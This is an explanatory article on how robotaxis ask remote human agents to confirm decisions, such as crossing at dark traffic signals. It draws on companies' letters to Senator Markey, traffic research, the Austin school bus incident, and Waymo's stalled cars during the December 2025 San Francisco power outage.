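# Remote confirmation checks in autonomous vehicles and how they fail in large infrastructure outages

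## What is a remote confirmation check?

A remote confirmation check is a driverless car's request for a distant human to verify its reading of a scene or its plan before it goes ahead. Companies that run robotaxis (driverless taxis) use these checks as a second opinion in unusual situations, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones or a traffic light that has lost power. The phrase comes from Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which explains why some of the company's robotaxis added to congestion during a power cut in San Francisco that December.

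A traffic light that shows no light is called a dark signal. Waymo's cars treat an intersection with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The car stops, and usually its software then finds its turn and drives on. In some cases the software first sends a request to a remote agent to verify that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and the car stays where it is. The agent, perhaps in Arizona or the Philippines, looks at the intersection through the car's cameras and replies. The software compares the reply with what the sensors show at that moment, and the car either crosses or keeps waiting.

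### Who drives while the car waits

The car's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it without a human driver, stays in control throughout this exchange. The agent gives remote assistance, which means sending the ADS information or advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a distant human directly controls the steering, braking or acceleration.

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE, formally defines both remote assistance and remote driving. *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues, 2021) compares those definitions with the many rival terms in use. The standard separates the two by whether a human performs any of the "dynamic driving task", which covers detecting and responding to objects, planning manoeuvres, and controlling steering and speed. In remote assistance, the automated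 driving system (ADS) performs that task the whole time, and the human faces no real-time deadline. In remote driving, the human performs some or all of it live.

A confirmation check is a form of remote assistance, though it is close to the line between assistance and driving. Bogdoll and colleagues list object classification as a possible task for a remote assistant, but note that it is part of the driving task, so strictly the human could not hand the result to the ADS. An agent who confirms that a light is out, and not just hard to see, is doing something very similar to classifying an object. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025) count it as remote assistance when a human approves or rejects a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed and will itself carry out. That description fits a confirmation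 check fairly well.

Wolf and colleagues also define remote monitoring as a person watching a vehicle's status and surroundings from a distance, without doing other tasks at the same time. Waymo's agents, as described in *Advice, not control* (2026), instead respond to specific requests and do not continuously watch a car or a set of cars. An agent therefore normally learns of a particular car's difficulty only when that car's request arrives.

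A minimal risk condition is a stable stopped state that a vehicle reaches when it cannot or should not continue, ideally out of traffic. A car waiting for an answer at a dark signal has also stopped, and a driver stuck behind it could not tell the two states apart, but its trip is still under way and it occupies a traffic lane.

### The life of a request

The most detailed public accounts of what happens between question and answer are in letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. The collection opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, written for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. It also includes ten pages from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations.

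A request starts with an ambiguous scene. According to McNamara's letter, Waymo's ADS contacts an agent when more context might help, even when it could confidently proceed, so not every request holds up the car. Requests affect traffic only when the car stays stopped until a person has dealt with them, as happens with some requests at dark signals.

The agent then needs to see the situation the car is in. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live feeds from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software perceives around the car. Agents can also rewind the feeds, which could show which vehicle arrived first at a junction where the traffic lights are out. Motional, a robotaxi company with agents in Las Vegas, has its vehicles send a proposed plan along with the context, so an agent may only have to approve the plan.

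Waymo's agents share a pool instead of being assigned to particular cars, and the system matches each request with a free agent whom Waymo has certified for that kind of request. The tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo tests agents separately for each task, so some of the agents on duty may not be qualified to answer a given request. Unanswered requests form the backlog. It must be short on an ordinary day, because McNamara put the average time from request to advice at "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent takes to look and respond.

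The exchange consists of questions and answers. In Waymo's example, a car reaches a construction site with an unusual line of cones and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. An agent can mark a lane as closed or request that the car use a particular lane. In the most complex cases, the agent proposes a whole path to the ADS. Verifying that a car may cross a dark junction seems to be one of the simpler jobs, though the agent still has to understand a scene they have never seen before. Handling time is the time one agent spends on one request, and Waymo measures its agents on both handling time and accuracy.

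The ADS checks an agent's advice against current conditions before acting on it, and may reject or delay it. McNamara pointed Markey to a published video in which the car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist will shortly be in the way. So at a dark signal, the ADS must still find a safe gap in the cross traffic after the agent says yes. The reliability of this second check is disputed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a Waymo car that passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended, after an agent had supplied incorrect information.

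If the ADS accepts the advice, the car moves off and the agent becomes available to help other cars. If it does not, the car may stay put, and Waymo may have to send someone to drive it away (manual retrieval).

The ADS often resolves a request before an agent replies. It keeps working on the problem while it waits, and the scene can change. For example, a van blocking the lane may pull out, so the car can continue without help. McNamara wrote that "a vast majority" of requests end this way, which presumably saves the agents a lot of work on ordinary days. Waiting may not help as much during a power cut, because it doesn't restore a dark signal, and the ADS may be no better able to handle the junction a minute later. Waymo's filing to the Commission is consistent with this, since it describes cars that wait at such junctions until agents address their requests.

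### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote staff. The companies use different names for these staff. Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional said it does not use remote assistance operators, but described "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who do much the same job. The table summarizes the replies. Some of the delays it lists come from follow-up answers that Markey's office reported.

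| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | Stated delay on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to trucks | Coppell, Texas; Pittsburgh | None given |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
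| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car; drive it at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Austin; Palo Alto | None given |
| Waymo | Give information and suggest paths | Arizona; Michigan; two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |

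Unlike the other companies, Tesla lets its agents take direct control of a car after every other option has failed. This is remote driving, though Tesla limits its scope and duration. Tesla allows it so that an agent can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to retrieve it.

Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but one of its tools comes close to it. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the travel lane. Nobody had used the tool outside training when McNamara wrote. He also reported that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and examined, among other things, whether its agents' work met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The auditors confirmed that the programme followed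 the industry's best practice.

Markey asked how often vehicles request help, per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions human input changes the vehicle's plan. All seven companies declined to say. Tesla's letter skips the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d). May Mobility argued that its rate changes too quickly for past results to be useful, and that figures from different companies would not be comparable. Waymo claimed trade secrecy but said that its requests per mile have fallen materially over time. Motional did not disclose the number of requests, but said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now.

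The companies are right that a raw count of requests would lump together very different events, such as a request that a car settles for itself in two seconds and one that holds it at a junction for a minute. A breakdown by type would address this, but the companies published none. Without some measure of how often cars send requests, outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity a remote team has on a normal day or how large a surge it could handle.

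As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* notes that the company had previously kept such figures confidential. About half the agents work in the Philippines. The US half includes the Event Response Team, Waymo's most experienced agents. Their main job is to resolve events in the field such as collisions, towing and encounters with police, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

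The ratio alone is a poor measure of workload, but Waymo's figures give a rough upper limit on the time agents could spend on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week at the time, so agents working without a break would have had less than two minutes per trip. They actually spend less time than that, but how much less is unknown. The arrangement depends on most cars needing no human help most of the time.

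The fleet has grown since. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* put it at over 3,800 vehicles later the same year. The article also says Waymo employs only 70 remote agents, but this misreads the February figure, which was the number working at one moment. Agents work in shifts, so the total staff must be larger. Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count. If 70 agents were on duty for 3,800 vehicles, each would cover about 54, but Waymo told Markey that its staffing would change with the rate of requests, so the number on duty may well have changed.

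### Two kinds of delay

The delays in the table are network latency, the time information takes to travel between vehicle and agent. Markey's office treats the differences between companies as a safety problem in themselves, and cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about steering a car from another city, but it matters much less for a confirmation check, because a car standing still at a junction can wait a fraction of a second longer. The office acknowledges in its report that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

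Markey's office took the slower link to the Philippines as evidence that distance matters. McNamara had, in effect, already argued that the network route matters more than distance, because Waymo's centres in Arizona and Michigan are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Whoever is right, the two links differ by a tenth of a second each way. An old picture of a moving scene could still mislead an agent, which is one reason the ADS checks advice before acting on it.

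Waiting for a free agent is a separate delay from latency, which in McNamara's letter excludes the time it takes to assign a request, review it and respond. The wait adds seconds on a quiet day. Unlike latency, it can grow without any fault in the network, because it depends on how many requests are ahead and how long each one takes. If, for illustration, one agent spends 30 seconds on each request and ten cars are already in line, the next car waits five minutes before the agent looks at its cameras, while moving that agent from Manila to Phoenix would save a fifth of a second on the round trip.

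Waymo has not published waiting times for the San Francisco outage. It stated in its filing only that responses took longer than usual from about 5 pm, when confirmation requests rose well above their normal volume. One benchmark for these waits is the Commission's definition of a stoppage event, which is a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside assistance. That threshold is 800 times Waymo's median latency within the United States.

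Safeguards against a lost connection may not help when remote agents have a backlog of requests. Motional, Nuro and Waymo all told Markey that their vehicles can stop safely on their own if they lose the connection, but in a backlog the connection still works and the car is waiting for an answer. According to Aurora's letter, its truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if a remote specialist fails to respond for any reason, which would include a backlog. Zoox said it tracks in real time how busy its agents are and, when they are under strain, can call in more agents, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available for rides.

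## Why would a driverless car ask before crossing at a dark traffic light?

At a dark traffic light, every driver has to judge when it is safe to cross, and a driverless car's software is sometimes unsure of the facts behind that judgement. In California, a driver who comes to an intersection with inoperative signals must stop, and may then go on with caution when it is safe. This summary of the law comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2761* (2018), which would have amended the rule but never passed. The rule does not explain how to decide that crossing is safe. In a confirmation check, the car puts that question to a remote agent.

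### The rule at a dark signal

The 2005 text of the California Code also required the driver on the left to yield when two vehicles entered a dark intersection from different roads at the same time. If one of the roads ended at the intersection, however, a driver on that road had to yield to traffic on the road that continued.

Florida's statute, *Vehicle approaching intersection in which traffic lights are inoperative* (2024), is worded differently and requires drivers to stop as they would at a stop sign. A driver whose own light is out must stop even if other lights at the intersection still work. Minnesota's official advice is to treat a dead signal like a stop sign, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?* A car that stops at every dark signal and waits for its turn would comply in all three states.

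Officials usually teach drivers to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop (a four-way stop at an ordinary crossroads). After Hurricane Irma, two deadly crashes at dead signals in one county prompted Florida's highway safety department to remind drivers of the rule: "First to stop, first to go" (News4Jax, *Traffic signal not operating?*, 2017).

Drivers at a dark signal don't have a stop sign in front of them, as they would at an all-way stop. They have to notice that the light is out, and someone who doesn't notice may drive through without stopping. A partial failure can be worse, because drivers on the cross street may have a working green light and no reason to stop. A car that stops, waits for its turn and assumes that the others will do the same could then pull out in front of cross traffic.

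### How much traffic an all-way stop can carry

An all-way stop is slow even when everyone follows the rule. Each driver has to stop, work out whose turn it is, and pull away from rest. Two cars facing each other can sometimes cross together, but otherwise vehicles cross more or less one at a time. A working signal releases a whole line of cars, and once the first few are moving, the rest follow at short intervals.

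The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reports Stan Teply's measurements of how quickly cars cross the stop line on a green light. The flow in a lane peaked at around 2,000 vehicles an hour between 15 and 30 seconds after the light turned green, then fell to closer to 1,800. These rates apply only while the light is green, so the lane carries fewer vehicles over a full hour.

Wu (2002) compared models of an all-way stop with one lane on each approach. The model in the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference, gave a total of 1,450 to 1,550 cars an hour across all approaches, and an alternative gave 1,600 to 2,000. Al-Kaisy and Doruk (2023), in *Capacity at All-Way Stop Control Intersections*, filmed a real intersection in Bozeman, Montana, over four days and measured a total capacity of only 400 to 1,400 vehicles an hour. They link most of that variation to pedestrians,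 which suggests that capacity would be low in a dense city centre.

As a rough illustration, assume each street has one lane in each direction and a green light for 27 seconds of every minute. At 1,800 vehicles an hour per lane during green, the signal could pass about 3,200 vehicles an hour in total, roughly twice the *Highway Capacity Manual* model's figure for an all-way stop. Left turns would lower the signal's total. The gap would probably be larger on wider streets, because a green light can release several lanes at once, while drivers at an all-way stop must still take turns with cross traffic.

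A citywide power cut would therefore cause serious congestion even without robotaxis, so it would be unfair to blame them for all of it. But a robotaxi that misses its turn holds up more traffic at a dark signal than it would on an empty street. If, again for illustration, four approaches share 1,500 vehicles an hour equally, one car leaves each approach about every ten seconds. A robotaxi that waits ten seconds at the line for an answer makes its lane miss one turn, and one that waits two minutes makes it miss about twelve.

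### How people drive when the lights are out

The evidence on how many drivers stop at dark signals is mostly anecdotal. After a storm in Minnesota, a reader told the Minnesota Star Tribune that she was surprised by how many people drove straight through the dead lights in her neighbourhood. Her account is plausible, but it doesn't show what share of drivers fail to stop.

In *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems*, Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues (2009) analysed crashes at dark signals in New York State from 2003 to 2007. In 77.7% of them, one vehicle struck another at a right angle, as you would expect when a driver fails to stop or two drivers both think it is their turn. Another 11.2% were rear-end collisions. Crashes with injuries were nearly twice as common as crashes without.

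Intersections with turn bays accounted for 47% of the dark-signal crashes, compared with 29% of all crashes in the state, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that these intersections are more dangerous when the power is out. They may be right, since drivers there have more lanes to keep track of. But cities also tend to put signals at large junctions with turn bays, which would explain some of the difference.

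Several reports describe a jump in crashes after storms knocked out signals. Austin, Texas, had three times as many crashes in the days after an ice storm as a year earlier, according to the Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc hazards across Austin* (2023). Ice on the roads must account for some of that, but the county's ambulance service still saw spikes in collisions well after the thaw. In the week after Hurricane Beryl, twelve people were severely injured at traffic lights around Houston, according to state records reviewed in Houston Landing's *Traffic crashes injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl*. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, dead signals led to many minor accidents and slowed emergency vehicles, according to *Blackout in Spain*, an analysis of the effects on ambulance services.

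A Michigan study offers a cleaner comparison, though it concerns flashing signals. Some cities set their lights to flash late at night, so that drivers on the minor road stop and then yield to the major one. *Safety Evaluation of Discontinuing Late-Night Flash Operations at Signalized Intersections* reports that Gaberty and Barbaresso found a 91% fall in angle crashes at 59 intersections in Oakland County after normal signals replaced the night-time flashing. It was unclear whether the county had picked intersections with unusually bad records. If it had, some of the fall would have happened anyway, because crash numbers tend to return to average after an unusually bad period. Still, drivers at a dark signal don't get even the warning that a flashing light provides.

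The best evidence on the other side comes from California, where utilities cut power to large areas in the autumn of 2019 to keep their lines from starting wildfires. Harding, Tarr and colleagues, in *The association of Public Safety Power Shutoffs and motor vehicle crashes* (2025), compared daily crashes across the state's 58 counties. They expected more crashes during the shutoffs, but the county-days with the largest shutoffs had 7% fewer crashes per resident than county-days without shutoffs. A second measure, based on the share of households without power, showed a 5% drop at the highest level, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

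Harding and colleagues suggest that people changed how they drove. Some may also have stayed at home, and none of the effects was statistically significant once the analysis accounted for miles driven on freeways. County totals could also hide the danger at a few hundred intersections if most of the county's roads never had a signal. In addition, the utilities had to warn their customers in advance, which nobody could do before the San Francisco outage.

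The two sets of findings can both be true. A dark intersection is probably more dangerous for each car that crosses it, while the total number of crashes stays flat because fewer people drive or they take more care. None of these studies gives the number of crashes per crossing of a dark signal, which one would want in order to judge a driverless car. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco outage, but without a crash rate for human drivers for comparison, it is hard to tell whether a car that crossed on its own judgement would be safer than the drivers around it.

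### What the software may not know

An ADS typically has a detailed map that includes the position of each traffic light and the lanes it controls. As the car approaches, the software searches the camera images around those positions for a lit lamp and classifies its colour. A lit lamp is fairly easy to find because it is bright and comes in only a few colours. A dark traffic light is harder to identify because it is a dull box against a cluttered background, and the main evidence that it is dark is that the software found no lit lamp.

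A car may also fail to find a lit lamp for other reasons. A lorry or a tree may hide the lamp, or low sun behind it may wash out the picture. One lamp may have burnt out while the rest of the signal works. LED lamps pulse faster than the eye can see, so a camera with a short exposure can capture one while it is off. The map may be out of date, showing a signal that a road crew has since moved or covered. More cameras and lamps help with most of these problems, since a lorry rarely blocks every light at a junction, but they help little when the sun is shining straight down the street.

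If the software mistakes a hidden red light for a dark signal, the car stops, waits for what looks like its turn, and drives into cross traffic that has a green light. If it mistakes a dark signal for a red light that it can't quite see, the car waits until something changes. The second mistake is much less dangerous, so a cautious designer will accept many needless stops to avoid one crossing on red.

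When a car's cameras find no working traffic light, the chance that the signal is really dark depends on how common dark signals are. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that the cameras miss a working light at one approach in 1,000. Missed lights then outnumber dark signals by about ten to one. When the cameras find no working light, the chance that the signal is really dark is only about 9%, so it makes sense for the car to ask for confirmation. Now suppose that half the signals in a district have lost power. With the same cameras, the chance rises to 99.9%, and the car has much less reason to ask, provided that its software can take the outage into account. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about outages.

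Software that correctly identifies a dark signal still has to predict what other drivers will do. At an all-way stop, people often settle who goes first with small cues, such as a wave or a slight roll forward. A driverless car can roll forward too, but it has no driver to wave, and it may misread a wave meant for it. Each driver's best move also depends on what the others do, because two drivers who both hold back get stuck and two who both go collide. A car that gives way whenever it is unsure might wait a long time, because impatient drivers soon learn that they can go first. A more assertive car gets across sooner but is more likely to collide with a driver who never noticed the dark signal, which the New York figures suggest is the usual kind of crash.

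A police officer directing traffic overrides the usual order of turns, so a car that follows the all-way-stop rule could be doing the wrong thing. The software has to detect a person standing in the road, recognize that person as an officer and work out whether a gesture applies to its own lane. Waymo noted that congestion during the San Francisco outage forced police to manage intersections by hand, so a car there could find an officer at one dead light but not at another a few blocks later.

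A remote agent can settle some of these doubts better than others. An agent may see at once that the shop windows and street lamps along the road are dark too, and that answer will hold until the power comes back. An agent may also recognize an officer more easily than the software does. The ADS itself decides whether there is a safe gap in the traffic, presumably because an agent's answer could be out of date within a second or two.

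Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that its software can confidently recognize inactive signals "in most contexts", and did so in the vast majority of cases in San Francisco. That seems believable given how many dark signals the cars crossed. The cars requested confirmation in the remaining cases, and even a small share of crossings can produce many requests when a whole fleet is driving through a blackout.

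### When is an answer worth the wait?

A check makes sense if it prevents more harm than the waiting causes. Let p0 be the chance of a harmful error if the car decides on its own, and p1 the chance if it asks first. Let H be the cost of the harm, W the wait in seconds, and k the cost of each second that the car stands still. Going ahead alone has an expected cost of p0 × H. Asking first costs p1 × H for the remaining risk, plus k × W for the delay. Asking is the cheaper choice when

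(p0 − p1) × H > k × W

The left side is the harm the check is expected to prevent, and the right side is the loss from waiting for it. Dividing both sides by H gives the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a request, which is k × W / H. This threshold is proportional to the wait, so if the wait grows from 10 seconds to 15 minutes (900 seconds), the check has to remove 90 times as much risk to be worth making.

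The table shows this with invented numbers, on the assumption that one harmful error is as bad as a million seconds of standing still.

| Wait for an answer | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies asking (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 minutes | 12 in 100,000 |
| 15 minutes | 90 in 100,000 |

Suppose a check cuts the risk of a harmful error from 30 in 100,000 to 10 in 100,000. That reduction easily justifies a ten-second wait, but not a wait of more than 200 seconds. At 15 minutes, the harm from the delay is more than four times the benefit of the check.

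A fixed threshold for asking causes trouble when answers slow down. After years of answers that arrive within ten seconds, a company might reasonably program its cars to ask whenever doing so reduces risk by at least 1 in 100,000. If a backlog then stretches the wait to 15 minutes, every request that reduces risk by between 1 and 90 in 100,000 does more harm than good, and each one also lengthens the wait for other cars. The software keeps sending these requests because its threshold doesn't account for the longer wait.

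Waymo has not published the rule its software uses, so this is a model of a sensible choice and may look nothing like the company's code. But it fits the history. Waymo said it set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now refining them to match its current scale. With a small fleet, answers would have come quickly and asking often would have had little downside.

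If anything, the factor of 90 is too low for a busy street, because it treats every second of waiting as equally harmful. The first few seconds add almost no delay, since the car has to stop at a dark signal anyway, but then a line forms. Suppose another car joins the line every ten seconds and nobody can get around. A ten-second stop then delays the people behind by a total of about 5 seconds. A 15-minute stop delays them by about 40,500 seconds, or more than 11 hours, which is 8,100 times as much. The true figure would be lower because many drivers would turn off or squeeze past long before then, but the total delay still grows faster than the wait does.

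An outage could also raise or lower the benefit of asking. When the car sees no light, the signal is much more likely to be dark than it would be on a normal day, so a second opinion about that is less useful. But the streets are also more chaotic, and officers may be directing traffic at some junctions, so crossing without help is riskier. A remote agent can help the car deal with the officers, but can't do much about a driver who is about to run through the intersection.

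Letting a car eventually move without a perfect guarantee of safety means trading some risk of injury against lost time, whether or not anyone has written that trade down. Some readers will dislike a formula that makes it explicit. Delay can also cause harm, since a stationary car can be hit from behind or hold up an ambulance.

A more practical problem is that the company and the public may put different values into the formula. A robotaxi company could lose its permit over a crash on a red light, so its H is very high. Most of the delay falls on drivers behind the car, who are not the company's customers, so its k may be low. A company that used only its own values would have its cars ask more often than is best for the city. Any operator has this incentive, though nothing suggests that Waymo reasoned this way.

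p0 and p1 are also hard to measure because harmful errors are rare. In the example above, 7,000 crossings would lead to about two harmful errors on average without checks and about 0.7 with them. Either case could easily produce two errors, or none, in a single day. So a company couldn't tell from one outage, even one as large as San Francisco's, whether its checks made crossings safer. It would need simulation, or a record of how often its agents overruled a plan that would have gone wrong.

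### When the person gives the wrong answer

The case for asking depends on p1 being lower than p0, meaning that a person's answer makes the car safer. An incident involving a school bus in Texas shows how this assumption can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

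Shortly before 8 am on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then went past the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind did the same, but nobody crashed.

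By the formula, the check seems to have made things worse. The car had correctly stopped, and it moved only after the agent replied. If it would otherwise have waited until the bus folded in its stop arms, then asking led it to pass the bus illegally. But the software might have gone ahead on its own a little later.

Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo's cars that school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, and the pass on East Oltorf Street happened about a month later. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating another pass in Austin, on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

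All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the Austin case against them and asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither explanation looks strong. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who may work with a foreign licence are overseas. A short lag would not have changed the picture much, since the stop arms were still out when the car drove off. It seems more likely that the agent simply misread the picture, but that is a guess until the NTSB finishes its work.

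The wording of the question may also have mattered. The software asked for a fact about the scene, whether the signals were active, and then acted on the reply. A car can't easily double-check such an answer, because it asked when its own reading was uncertain. Advice about a path is easier to check, since the sensors can show whether the path is clear. "Is this light dark?" is also a question of fact, so the safeguard may be weakest there.

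Asking is safer than deciding alone only if agents rarely answer wrongly. Assume, for illustration, that they answer wrongly once in 5,000 requests, that the software catches half of those mistakes, and that the rest all lead to harm. Then p1 is 10 in 100,000, as in the earlier example. If tired or hurried agents made a mistake once in 1,000 requests instead, p1 would be 50 in 100,000. The car's own risk in the example was 30 in 100,000, so deciding alone would be safer even if the answer came instantly. No company has published an error rate for its agents, and it isn't known whether they make more mistakes during a surge.

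The Austin case shows that an agent's answer can be wrong even in good light, on a question with a clear answer. It is one error among a very large number of requests, so it can't show that agents are usually wrong. Human drivers also did badly on that street. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, and the other five were ordinary passenger vehicles.

Unlike with a school bus, when the agent confirms that a traffic light is dark, the car still has to find a gap in the traffic before crossing, so a wrong answer may do no harm if the cross street is empty. But the agent sees the junction through the car's own cameras, so if low sun has hidden a red light from the software, it may well have hidden it from the agent too.

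## What happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025?

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). That was nearly a third of the local customers of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that runs the substation. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped short of the dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve around them.

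Most of the exact times and counts come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo submitted the first on 30 January 2026, in answer to a Commission judge's questions. The second, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), followed two weeks later. The agency runs the city's streets and public transit, and it also wrote on behalf of the emergency management, fire and police departments. The two accounts are fairly consistent about the evening but less so about the afternoon.

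### Noon to 5 pm

Waymo detected the first dark signals at about noon, more than two hours before dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation. It did not explain in its filing why those signals had failed. The company said that for the first few hours its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals and kept carrying passengers.

Dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation at 2:18 pm. The first unit arrived at 2:20 and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. More units were on their way, so the crew had to spend time moving the car. At about 2:30, someone called 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems, about a robotaxi that was stuck at Divisadero Street and Geary Boulevard, where the light was out. It was the first 311 call about a stalled Waymo car that day, according to Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

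At about 3 pm, Waymo began to bring some cars back to its depots, citing power failures at its own facilities, not trouble on the road. Around the same time, the city's 911 dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. At 4 pm, the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that its cars were still serving the city and that it was monitoring the situation. The newspaper's account of the day appears in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

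### The surge in requests

Confirmation requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. Waymo has not explained the timing. Heavier evening traffic and nightfall may have contributed. The sun sets just before 5 pm in San Francisco in late December, and with the street lamps also out, unlit traffic lights and people crossing the street would have been harder to see. Without an hourly count of requests, these explanations are guesses.

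Agents fell behind, and over the next half hour stopped Waymo cars got in the way of two more emergency responses.

At 5:14 pm, dispatchers sent an ambulance to a location near Natoma and 7th Streets, and a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move the car, and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's filing gives no information about the patient.

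At 5:32 pm, dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire in Chinatown, near Grant Avenue. The city also sent robotaxi companies an emergency geofence, a message telling them to avoid the area, at 5:32 and again at 5:37. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but another unit came upon a Waymo car fully blocking Grant Avenue at Sacramento Street. Dispatchers called Waymo at 5:43 to have the car removed. One dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the first message.

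Mayor Daniel Lurie was at the Department of Emergency Management that evening. At 5:46 pm he texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, that a Waymo car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. He sent five messages in three hours, listing blocked locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset and asking about the fleet's status. Mawakana answered the first reports with a thumbs-up emoji.

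Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, nine minutes after the mayor's first text, but it isn't clear how far he prompted the decision. Lurie told reporters two days later that he had phoned Mawakana to ask her to "get the cars off the road immediately", and that Waymo had complied. But at a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had suspended the service because PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had proved too optimistic. Lurie called before 8:24 pm, but nobody has published the exact time, so Waymo may have suspended the service before he called.

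### After the suspension

Waymo cars remained on the streets after the suspension stopped new rides. Waymo let passengers finish their trips and directed empty cars to park or return to a depot. Cars returning to a depot may have had to cross several more dark intersections. Widely shared videos showed Waymo cars stuck outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets.

The city received the most reports of robotaxi trouble between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. Some of these reports may have been about cars that had stopped earlier, because people tend to wait before they complain. But 911 dispatchers kept calling Waymo's hotline until about 8 pm, and 311 calls about robotaxis continued until just after 10.

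Waymo announced the suspension shortly after 7 pm, according to Mission Local (2025). Mayor Lurie seems to have learned of it even later. At 8:24, Mawakana texted him that all the locations were clear, that they had "cleared before 7", and that her teams had meant to tell him. Lurie asked whether the cars were completely off the roads. She replied that all of them had pulled over or were heading back to base, and that nobody could hail a ride.

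Most customers had power again by about 9 pm, though more than 20,000 were still without it on Sunday morning, according to Common Dreams. Waymo resumed service on Sunday, except in areas still without power. SFMTA noted that some robotaxi incidents also occurred on the following days, but both filings give totals only for Saturday.

### What the numbers count

People have often confused the figures from that day with one another. The table sets out what each of them covers.

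| Figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 829 vehicles | Waymo | Waymo cars that operated for any length of time in the affected area, noon to 11 pm |
| More than 7,000 dark signals | Waymo | Times a Waymo car crossed a dark signal on Saturday |
| 1,593 stoppage events | Waymo | Stops of 120 seconds or more in the affected area, noon to 11 pm |
| Over 96% | Waymo | Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself |
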